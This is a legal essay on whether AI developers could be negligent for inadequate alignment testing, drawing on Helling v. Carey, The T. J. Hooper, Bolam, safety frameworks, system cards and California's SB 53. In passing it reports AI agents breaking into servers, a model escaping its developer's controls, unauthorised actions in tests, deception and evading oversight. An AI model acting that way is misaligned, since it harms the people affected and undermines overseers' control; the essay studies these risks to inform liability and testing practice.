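In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington decided that two eye doctors should have run a test that their profession did not customarily run. Barbara Helling first saw them in 1959 about short sight, and from 1963 she returned repeatedly with problems they blamed on her contact lenses. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968, when she was 32. By then, glaucoma, a disease in which rising eye pressure damages the optic nerve, had taken almost all her peripheral vision.

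Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but the state's highest court reversed the verdict and held them negligent as a matter of law, leaving only damages to be decided. The court called the test simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and had "no doubt" that it would reveal the disease.

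The judges did not do the arithmetic, which depends heavily on the test's accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the test costs $10. Doctors would spend $250,000 to find one case among 25,000 patients, which is a good bargain if it saves a young woman's sight. Now suppose that 5% of healthy patients get a falsely high reading and need $100 of further examination. That raises the total to about $375,000. If the test also misses half of the real cases, the cost of finding one doubles to about $750,000. Saving someone's sight may still be worth that much, but it is less obvious that a court should overrule a profession without hearing evidence on the figures.

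Critics focused on this weakness. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, pointed out that the test occasionally injures the cornea, that high pressure does not always mean glaucoma, and that normal pressure does not rule it out. According to *Importance of population-based studies in clinical practice*, a 2011 article, eye pressure alone has "very poor sensitivity and specificity", meaning it misses many cases and flags many healthy people. As recently as 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, found too little evidence to say whether screening adults does more good than harm, in its recommendation *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma*.

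Peizer also worried about how far the principle would extend, since blood counts, urine tests, electrocardiograms and many other examinations are cheap and safe. In *Helling v. Carey, Caveat Medicus*, Kelly and Manguno-Mire (2008) complain that the court weighed costs without expert help. They report that eye doctors nationwide changed their practice after the decision, which raised the cost of care without a matching reduction in disease.

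These are serious criticisms of *Helling* as a rule for everybody under 40, but they are weaker when applied to Helling herself. She had kept coming back with eye trouble, so her chance of having glaucoma was presumably higher than one in 25,000. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Washington considered a patient with much clearer warning signs. Elisabeth Gates was 54, her severe short sight doubled her risk, and her first pressure reading was borderline for glaucoma. Her doctor had two other simple, risk-free tests available and used neither. She returned 12 times in two years and ended up functionally blind. The court held that a jury could find him negligent, because a doctor should use such tests when earlier results are inconclusive or something suggests danger.

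*Gates* is the better guide for AI developers because an ambiguous result in one alignment test raises the probability of a dangerous tendency and so makes the next test more valuable. A developer whose agent used the password once in four hundred runs had such a result, and it should have read that run's transcript before deciding that the rate was acceptable.

Washington's legislature had tried to undo *Helling* in 1975. The original bill would have measured doctors against the skill and care "practiced" by others in their profession, but the version that passed said "possessed". The majority in *Gates* relied on that word, reasoning that eye doctors possessed the skill to give the extra tests whether or not they usually gave them. Two dissenting judges thought this defeated the law's plain purpose, and the committee report supports them, since it named *Helling* as the reason for the bill.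 The court later read another statute as adopting *Helling*'s principle of reasonable prudence, according to LexPlug's summary of *Harris v. Groth*. Other states have not followed *Helling*, as Kelly and Manguno-Mire note, so a plaintiff suing an AI developer elsewhere could cite it only as an example of the reasoning.

Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling* but would have limited it to simple, well-known and harmless tests that give definitive results, for a disease that doctors can stop if they find it early but cannot reverse if they find it late. He also admitted that holding careful doctors liable on this basis came close to strict liability. Few alignment tests would meet his conditions, but some are inexpensive. Anthropic publishes Petri, a free toolbox of alignment tests that works on any large language model. One model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and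 another scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used it in every Claude alignment assessment since Sonnet 4.5. A frontier developer that had run neither Petri nor anything similar could hardly argue that testing was too expensive, though it could fairly argue that a clean result would not have been definitive.

### What alignment testing costs

The computing cost of an agent test is often small. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models, or about $1.84 a run. Repeating everything eight times for reliability would cost about $320,000, compared with the article's figure of $50 million to $100 million for training a frontier language model. The leaderboard's runs measured capability, but a propensity evaluation uses the same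 kind of run.

Low prices matter because finding a rare fault can take many runs. At the leaderboard's average, the hospital developer's 400 runs cost about $740. If an agent breaks in once every 400 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that those runs will include no break-in. With 1,200 runs, the chance falls to 5%, for about $1,500 more. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs about 30,000 runs, which cost about $55,000. If customers will run the agent millions of times, a jury is unlikely to think that too much. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it does in a hospital, and extra runs won't correct the error if it doesn't.

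Evaluation costs vary widely around the average. One full evaluation of a single agent can cost $2,829 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and costs about $9,500 on PaperBench, which requires the agent to reproduce 20 research papers. The cost of agent tests is also harder to reduce. Researchers can cut some sets of written questions to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the largest comparable saving for agent tests is a factor of about 3.5.

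Staff time and realistic test environments add to the cost of testing. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that buying a single such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. One frontier developer dismissed this and told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price but expose strangers' computers to the model, and the strangers' expected losses would count as part of the burden. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer would probably struggle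 to present this to a jury as the economical choice.

Time may be scarcer than money. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Testers often share a single access point, and its usage limits prevent large tests. A developer could raise those limits at little cost, so it would struggle to defend them under the formula if an outside tester reached them before finding the fault.

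Developers' own reviews can be short as well. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour review before internal use, in which a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. By comparison, METR's independent investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, which the parties can extend. A plaintiff would have to say what another day or week would have added to Anthropic's review. Worse behaviour did surface later in internal use, but that only partly helps her case, because staff were giving the model real work and a longer run of the same assessments might still have missed the problem.

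### The cost of waiting

Delay can easily cost more than the test itself. If a new model would earn $5 million a day (another invented figure), a two-week test postpones $70 million in revenue, on top of the cost of computing. But revenue is a poor measure of the burden, because some of the money will arrive two weeks later and some will go to a competitor that serves its customers just as well. The more relevant loss is the good the model would have done in those two weeks.

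Much of that good goes to people who never pay the developer. The hospital agent installs security updates faster than overworked staff can, which protects patients from criminals who might otherwise shut the hospital down. Ramakrishnan sees negligence law's sensitivity to such benefits as one of its advantages over strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for every harm but cannot charge for every benefit, so it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. In a negligence case, the developer can argue that holding back a model also harms people.

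The argument is sound, but a developer could easily exaggerate it. A two-week delay only postpones a model's benefits, and most customers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The developer can sometimes release the safer parts first, for example by letting the agent update office computers while testers finish checking how it behaves around servers that run medical equipment. The burden of the test is then two weeks without automatic updates on those servers, which is much less than two weeks without the agent.

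### Probabilities nobody knows

Nobody knows the true values of the 2% and 5% figures, which is the largest weakness in the worked example. If well-informed experts put the chance of a dangerous tendency anywhere between 0.2% and 20%, the first test is worth between $300,000 and $30 million, and the formula cannot settle whether care required a $5 million test. It can still settle many other disputes, because a $50,000 test is worth running even at the lowest estimate, while a $100 million test is not worth running even at the highest.

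A court can also work backwards from the cost of a test to the risk that would justify it. With a $10 billion loss and the same chances of detection and repair, the $5 million test is worth its price if an untested model has more than a one-in-600 chance of causing the disaster. Expert witnesses can then argue about whether the risk is above or below that figure without agreeing on an exact number. Some probabilities can now be estimated from evidence. After Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one in five of its runs at UK AISI, a tester planning to repeat the exercise under the same conditions could not have called the risk unknown.

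The plaintiff has to prove breach, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This seems to reward a developer that avoids measuring anything. The expert standard in *Borel* partly prevents that, but a court applying it still wouldn't know what the missing measurement would have shown.

Very large losses create the opposite problem. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 million, so a lawyer can justify almost any test by positing a large enough loss. Peizer's fear that *Helling* had no stopping point applies more strongly here because glaucoma, unlike an AI catastrophe, had a measured frequency. Courts can reasonably demand evidence for the probability as well as the loss, and ask whether spending the money on a different test would have prevented more harm.

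However, treating an unproven probability as zero would be a mistake. Multiplying probability by harm also gives a certain loss of $10 million the same weight as a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, although many people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe. No developer could pay $10 trillion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest where the formula calls for the most care.

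In the hospital case, L is more likely to be set too low than too high. The jury will hear about one patient, but better testing would have protected patients in every hospital that used the agent, so L should include all their expected losses.

### Whether juries reason this way

Judges and scholars discuss the formula far more than jurors hear about it. California's standard jury instruction omits it, and some scholars argue that many courts don't actually apply it. Jacobson and Kanna, in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the Courts*, report that courts balance risks against benefits in ordinary negligence cases and in product design disputes. They found very few medical liability cases that directly involved a formal cost-effectiveness analysis, so it is hard to know how jurors would respond to one.

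The instruction Gates's lawyers proposed comes closer to the formula than California's does. Under it, jurors would have considered the seriousness of the risk of losing sight and, among other things, the further tests' cost, ease of use, risk to the patient and reliability. The trial judge refused to give the instruction, and the Supreme Court of Washington held that the refusal was a mistake. With "patient" changed to "public", the instruction would work well in a case about alignment testing, and a lawyer on either side could reasonably ask for something like it.

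Explicit arithmetic may hurt the defendant's case. In experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a car company more severely if it had carried out a cost-benefit analysis before leaving out a safety improvement. If the hospital agent's developer had written a memo that multiplied expected deaths by $10 million and concluded that customers did not need the alarm, the patient's lawyer would want the jury to see it, even if every figure were correct.

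## What other laboratories do as evidence of reasonable care

Jurors who dislike cost-benefit arithmetic can ask the easier question of whether other companies took the precaution. If every rival tests its agents against locked servers before release, a developer that skips the test will have to explain why. If no rival does, the developer will argue that nobody could have expected it to run the test. Lawyers call an industry's ordinary practice its custom. The leading case on how much custom proves is another of Judge Hand's barge cases.

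### Two tugs without radios

The dispute in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) began in March 1928, when two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three barges up the coast towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, and both sank off New Jersey with their cargoes of coal.

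Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, after a forecast from Arlington reached at least some of their captains. The evening forecast was worse, but nobody on the *Hooper* or the *Montrose* received it because the only radios aboard belonged to the crew and did not work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked the radios.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, since only one towing line did so. He still held the tugs' owner liable because a good set cost little, worked fairly reliably and gave the barges a great deal of protection. The owner had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss because the barges were in poor condition too. Hand conceded that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts ultimately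 decide what care is required, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Hand didn't strictly need that passage, because some tugs had radios and some did not. He thought that when some operators find a device necessary, a court can at least conclude "that they were right, and the others too slack". This narrower reasoning is probably more useful against an AI developer than the famous passage, because there are only a few frontier developers, they test in different ways, and a plaintiff will often be able to find one that did more than the defendant.

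### What custom proves

The modern rule is in section 13 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts. Complying with custom is evidence of care "but does not preclude a finding of negligence" (quoted in H2O's teaching materials, *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). Departing from custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may still find that the defendant was careful. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, available from NMOneSource, compliance with industry custom similarly "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive".

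Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions about technology and found that courts follow this rule. Complying with a standard, whether an informal custom or a formal document, almost never won the case for a defendant by itself, and failing to comply was rarely enough for a plaintiff to win. They write that the law treats custom as "a floor of knowledge, not as a ceiling of obligation".

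New York's highest court explained why custom matters in negligence cases in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). A tenant had been severely cut when the ordinary glass of his shower door shattered, and landlords had commonly used safety glass for years. The court reasoned that a custom reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives everyone in the business a chance to learn of the precaution. A custom counts even if it isn't universal, as long as it is well enough defined that the defendant knew or should have known of it.

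The first of those reasons is weak for alignment testing, because only a handful of companies have been doing it, and only for a few years, and none can be sure that its tests work. The other two are stronger, because a test that a competitor runs on every model is practical, and developers publish enough about their tests for rivals to learn that they exist.

The parties will also argue about whose custom matters, because the rule compares a defendant with others in similar circumstances. A start-up with forty employees will object to a comparison with Google, and that objection deserves some sympathy if the start-up's model is also less dangerous. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights will object that it cannot monitor customers as OpenAI does, but that objection is weaker because the developer chose to publish the weights.

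### What the safety frameworks cover

Developers describe their testing in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which risks a company will test for and how it will respond, while a system card reports the tests the company ran on a particular model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The table shows what METR recorded for the best-known developers, and adds Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the twelve.

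| Developer | Risks in its framework, December 2025 | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Schedule for evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
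| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu AI | No framework among the twelve | – | – | – |

Only three of the twelve frameworks (Google DeepMind's, xAI's and South Korean company Naver's) list misalignment or loss of control by name. The others mostly concern what a model can do, especially for someone who wants to build a weapon or attack a computer network. A plaintiff who relied on the frameworks alone could prove a fairly solid custom of capability evaluation. That wouldn't help the hospital patient much, because her complaint is about what the agent did, and the developer already knew it could do it.

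### What the system cards report

System cards are better evidence of alignment testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a long chapter on the subject. OpenAI tested whether the model respects warnings and automated review, whether it exploits a planted weakness while working on hard ExploitGym problems, and whether it deceives users about its coding or a broken search tool. Other tests put the model in realistic workplaces, checked whether it went looking for messages from other agents, and looked for signs that it was tailoring its behavior to the grader. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks to forecast how often the model would misbehave.

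At least two of these tests, the ones involving ExploitGym and other agents' messages, resemble what went wrong in the Hugging Face break-in in July. So an incident can turn into a published test within two months. The list had changed by October, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a test of "blocker deception" that was missing from the original September contents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included it again in November.

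Anthropic tests for similar problems by different methods. *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, the summary of its Claude Mythos Preview card, lists evidence from pilot use, cheating during training, an automated audit of the model's behaviour and outside testers, followed by case studies of destructive actions and honesty. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reported an overall level of misaligned behaviour, measured by an automated assessment that covers deception by the model and its willingness to help a user who wants to do harm.

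Other developers have taken very different approaches. In 2025, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need in order to deceive its developer. These tests measure capability, so they do not show whether a model is honest. In August of that year, xAI set its limit for release at a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a public test that pressures models to state things they do not believe. If the whole industry adopted that limit, it could well be what Hand described as a calling that lags behind reasonable care. A jury would not have to accept that a model is safe to release if it lies slightly less than half the time under pressure.

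Based on this evidence, an expert witness could fairly testify that leading developers test for deception and for damaging actions by AI agents before they release a model. She could not name a standard method, a minimum number of runs or an agreed passing score. Her testimony would weigh heavily against a developer that had done no propensity evaluation, but not against one that had chosen a different propensity evaluation from Anthropic's.

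### Outside testers and internal use

OpenAI's September card includes alignment evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a company that specialises in testing models for deception. Anthropic had METR examine Claude Fable 5.1, although the METR findings that Anthropic reports are about the model's ability to speed up AI research. Some outside testing before release is now normal at these two companies, but how much time and access the testers get is less settled.

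SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for one such test. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio found that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on that test. The test was for misuse rather than misalignment, but a plaintiff could use it to show that three weeks of outside testing is practical and that a developer can act on the results before launch.

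Practice has changed most for internal use. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. It also began monitoring all tool-enabled use of Astra, with a system that pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply. Anthropic already had its 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview. California now also requires large frontier developers to cover internal deployment in their published frameworks, so a developer that tests only before public release increasingly departs from industry practice.

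American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by using improvements the defendant made after the accident, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make them. Under this rule, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's September controls to show that OpenAI was careless in July. But the rule normally protects only the company that made the improvement, so someone injured in November by a different developer's agent could use OpenAI's controls as evidence of what that developer should have been doing.

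### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how far apart the developers are. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. The researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

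The weighted totals were low. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That is well above any real company's total because different companies did best on different criteria.

This gap is relevant to the burden of precaution in the Hand formula. Developers often defend an omission by calling the precaution impractical or premature, but that defense is hard to maintain when a direct competitor has already committed to the precaution. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about feasibility without discussing negligence. On their criterion of having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, the median score was zero but Anthropic scored 75%, so a developer could not credibly argue that AI companies are unable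 to appoint one. The gap was widest for governance overall, where the best-of-peers score was 75% and the median 20%, and governance precautions need the least new science.

Feasibility alone does not show that reasonable care requires a precaution. A rival's precaution may cost more than the harm it prevents, or the rival may have adopted it for publicity. Hand relied on his findings that radios were cheap, reliable and protective, as well as on one towing line's use of them. The 54% figure also does not prove that any single company could afford everything on the list. That matters little in an individual case, where the court weighs only the precaution that the plaintiff names. It would matter more if many plaintiffs each named a different precaution and courts ended up requiring the whole list without considering its total cost.

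On some criteria, copying the best competitor would hardly help. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and their plans for a model that escapes control mostly described open research. A plaintiff who attacks these omissions cannot point to a competitor that took the precaution, as one could with radios, and must rely on Hand's broader statement that a whole industry can lag. She would have a reasonable case on unknown risks, since a developer can pay people to look for them without inventing anything. Loss of control would be harder, because Choi is probably right that reasonable care does not include research that nobody has yet turned into practice.

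The study also found that several companies measure risk relative to what their competitors are doing. A company might then relax a safeguard because a rival had released a similar model without it, and the rival might later do the same. Each could truthfully claim to be following custom even as their safeguards weakened. This is the best practical reason not to let an industry set its own standard.

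The scores have serious limits as evidence in court, though. They measure what companies promise in documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic's framework did not list misalignment among its main risks, yet Anthropic tests for it extensively. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. A defence lawyer would add that the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The study is most useful to a plaintiff's expert as a list of precautions to ask about. To prove what rival companies do, she would still need their system cards, their records or their employees' testimony.

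### Judging developers as professionals

For some occupations, American law has traditionally treated custom as the standard of care. A jury in a medical malpractice trial asks whether the doctor departed from customary practice, and may not substitute its own idea of reasonable care. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether the people who build AI models should get the same treatment.

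Choi thinks an occupation deserves this customary care standard if its work is an inexact art that depends on judgement, those judgements carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society needs the service. The standard protects practitioners from liability when they follow a recognised minority school, even if most colleagues disagree. Choi argued in 2020 that software developers meet all three conditions, but is less sure about AI. Harm from AI is unavoidable, but modern deep learning may leave less room for individual judgement than ordinary software does, and in 2024 AI was not yet an essential service. Choi therefore preferred strict liability for the time being. Later, courts could apply the customary care standard to the parts of the work where experts still disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they have reached a consensus.

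The professional standard would not always favour developers. Choi points out that it would require AI experts to testify about their industry's customs, which would reveal a good deal of private practice. The rule against claims for purely financial loss also does not apply to professional malpractice. That exception probably wouldn't help the customer whom a sales agent defrauded, because the accountants in *Ultramares* were professionals too and still owed no duty of care to a lender who was not their client.

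A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that the professional standard would strengthen people pushing for better development practices, because courts would enforce the AI community's customs. But Sharma (2025), who wants AI engineering to become a real profession with institutions that govern it, argues that changing the standard of care is unlikely to reform how companies build AI without those institutions and a change of culture among engineers. This seems right. Doctors have licensing boards, long training and a duty to patients that can conflict with what a hospital wants. An AI engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing has none of that support, and the company's executives decide when to release it.

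American medical law is moving away from the model these scholars would borrow. In 1974, the court in *Helling* refused to let eye doctors' custom decide the case. In 2024, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute finalised a restatement under which custom informs the standard for doctors but does not determine it. Peters (2024), a law professor who advised the drafters, defends the change and argues that juries can apply the new standard responsibly. State courts may or may not adopt it, but it would be strange for them to let AI developers' custom set the standard of care while doctors are losing that privilege.

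England has kept more of the privilege. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had used neither a relaxant drug nor physical restraints, and medical opinion was divided about both. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. English courts apply the rule to other skilled occupations. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis.

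An English judge might well treat alignment testing as skilled work to which *Bolam* applies, but a responsible body of opinion would be hard to find. Medicine has thousands of practitioners who do not work for the defendant, whereas most people who have tested a frontier model before release work for one of a few companies, and many of the rest depend on those companies for access. The "body" supporting a developer's method could consist largely of its own former staff. *Bolitho* would give the judge some protection against this. For example, if experts defended a developer for testing its agent only on tasks it had permission to finish, the judge could ask how those tests would show what the agent does when it reaches a server it has no permission to access.

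### A field without settled practice

The main objection to the professional standard is that AI testing has no settled practice for courts to enforce. Hurwitz and Lu place AI in the earliest stage of a technology's development, when competing designs multiply and nobody agrees on how to measure performance. Choi quotes the US government's AI risk framework on the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". The changing contents of OpenAI's system cards suggest that practice is not fully settled even within one company.

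Choi answers that the professional standard exists for fields where experts disagree. It allows several approaches until one proves better, and courts could still punish conduct that every school of thought would condemn. Practice may also settle sooner than the objection assumes. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and American courts began admitting them as evidence in 1897. Hurwitz and Lu recount that X-rays soon became standard medical practice, partly because surgeons wanted protection if a patient sued. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they use similar methods, so they could converge on a standard practice at least as fast.

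Until they do, the choice between the two standards matters because a gap in custom has opposite effects under each. Under the ordinary rule, the jury decides what reasonable care required when there is no custom, as Hand did with the radios. Under the professional rule, the plaintiff has to prove a departure from accepted practice, and she may lose because there was no practice to depart from. The professional rule would therefore give an industry the most protection when it is young and knows least about the risks.

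The hospital agent's developer had left its login alarm off for customers. In September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring for misalignment whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools, and acknowledged that this took significant computing power. If the hospital agent came out in October, an American jury applying the ordinary rule could decide that its developer should have monitored customers' copies too, though the jury would also hear how much computing power that takes. Under a professional standard, the developer could call engineers from two other laboratories to testify that they did not yet monitor their customers' agents either, and the patient would probably lose on that point.

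## What statutes, codes and written standards prove

A plaintiff who cannot prove a custom may still be able to rely on a written rule. If a statute had required developers to monitor customers' agents, the hospital agent's developer could not have defended itself by calling engineers from rival laboratories to testify that they didn't do it either. No American statute requires such monitoring, but California has required the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Europe has a code of practice, and standards bodies have written guidance that any company can adopt.

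### When breaking a statute is negligence in itself

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man drove a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required, and a car hit and killed him. When his widow sued the car's driver, the state's highest court held that the unexcused lack of lights was "negligence in itself". The jury could not find that driving without them was reasonable, because the legislature had already decided that question.

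Courts apply this rule, called negligence per se, only if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. The usual illustration is the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), in which a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease.

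The violation must also be relevant to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. Hurwitz and Lu recount that New York's highest court refused to infer negligence from the missing licence, because it did not show that he had treated her badly. Similarly, a late safety report does not show that a developer tested its model carelessly. Courts also excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the same court excused pedestrians who had walked on the wrong side of a highway, because the side the statute required was more dangerous that evening.

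States differ in how much a violation proves. In California it creates a presumption of negligence, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. New York treats violating a state statute as negligence in itself, but violating an agency's rule only as evidence of negligence. In every state, the doctrine works best when the law requires something concrete, such as lighting a vehicle at night. A statute that only tells companies to be reasonably safe gives the jury no more guidance than ordinary negligence law does.

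### Why obeying the law is not a complete defence

A defendant that obeyed every relevant statute may still have been negligent, because legislatures usually write minimum requirements for ordinary situations and revise them slowly. For example, driving at the speed limit in thick fog can be negligent. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2022 decision in which a Washington appeals court rejected the argument that regulations set the standard of care.

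The main exception is federal pre-emption, under which federal law displaces conflicting state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empted her state negligence claim, because federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings although the federal regulator had approved the label. Hurwitz and Lu conclude that courts rarely infer pre-emption unless Congress or the regulator has been clear. A frontier developer has an even weaker argument for pre-emption than the drug company had, since no federal agency approves models before release.

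### What the written rules require

Five documents matter most for alignment testing. None of them gives an injured person a new right to sue.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on testing | Effect on private claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; summarise the assessments at release | Only the Attorney General can seek penalties; other remedies survive |
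| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same, described "in detail" | Expressly creates no private claim; other remedies survive |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Evaluate models for loss of control and three other risks | Left to each country's law |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, published in 2023 | Measure risks, document the methods and decide whether to proceed | None |
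| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, published in 2023; companies can be certified | Run a management system that includes documented checks of AI systems | None |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause this in one of three ways:

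- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last two describe misalignment, or at least include it. The legislature also asked what crime the act would be if a person had committed it, which is the same test Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. His fraudulent sales agent would fit California's definition, which includes theft by false pretence, but only if it cheated people out of more than $1 billion.

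California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to have a framework describing how it looks for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. Neither law names a test that the developer must run, and a company could probably satisfy much of this with a vague description. New York's requirement is slightly stricter, because the text published by the New York State Senate says the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these matters, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

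California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Those two conditions leave a developer considerable room to decide that an escape like the one at OpenAI does not qualify. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so a plaintiff would have to get the information from the developer during the lawsuit.

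### Whether a victim can use these statutes

The hospital patient would gain little from SB 53, because she is one person and the legislature was worried about disasters. Suppose instead that the agent's updates switch off heart monitors in 300 hospitals on the same night, and 60 patients die or suffer serious injury. Suppose also that the developer's framework promised a review of how the agent responds to access restrictions, but the developer skipped it to meet a launch date. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so skipping the review broke the law. A victim could then argue that she belongs to the protected class and suffered the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent.

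The developer would still describe the night as 300 separate incidents. It would also argue that a law enforced only by the Attorney General, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, was never meant to help private plaintiffs. New York's statute strengthens that argument by disclaiming any private right of action. But the plaintiff would be suing for negligence and using the statute only to prove breach, and both legislatures preserved rights and remedies under other law. Courts could reasonably rule for either side, so a plaintiff's lawyer would be unwise to rely on negligence per se alone.

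The legislative findings may be more useful than the duties. Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", which is close to an official finding of custom. Both also wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. That language gives a judge some support for applying ordinary negligence law to frontier models.

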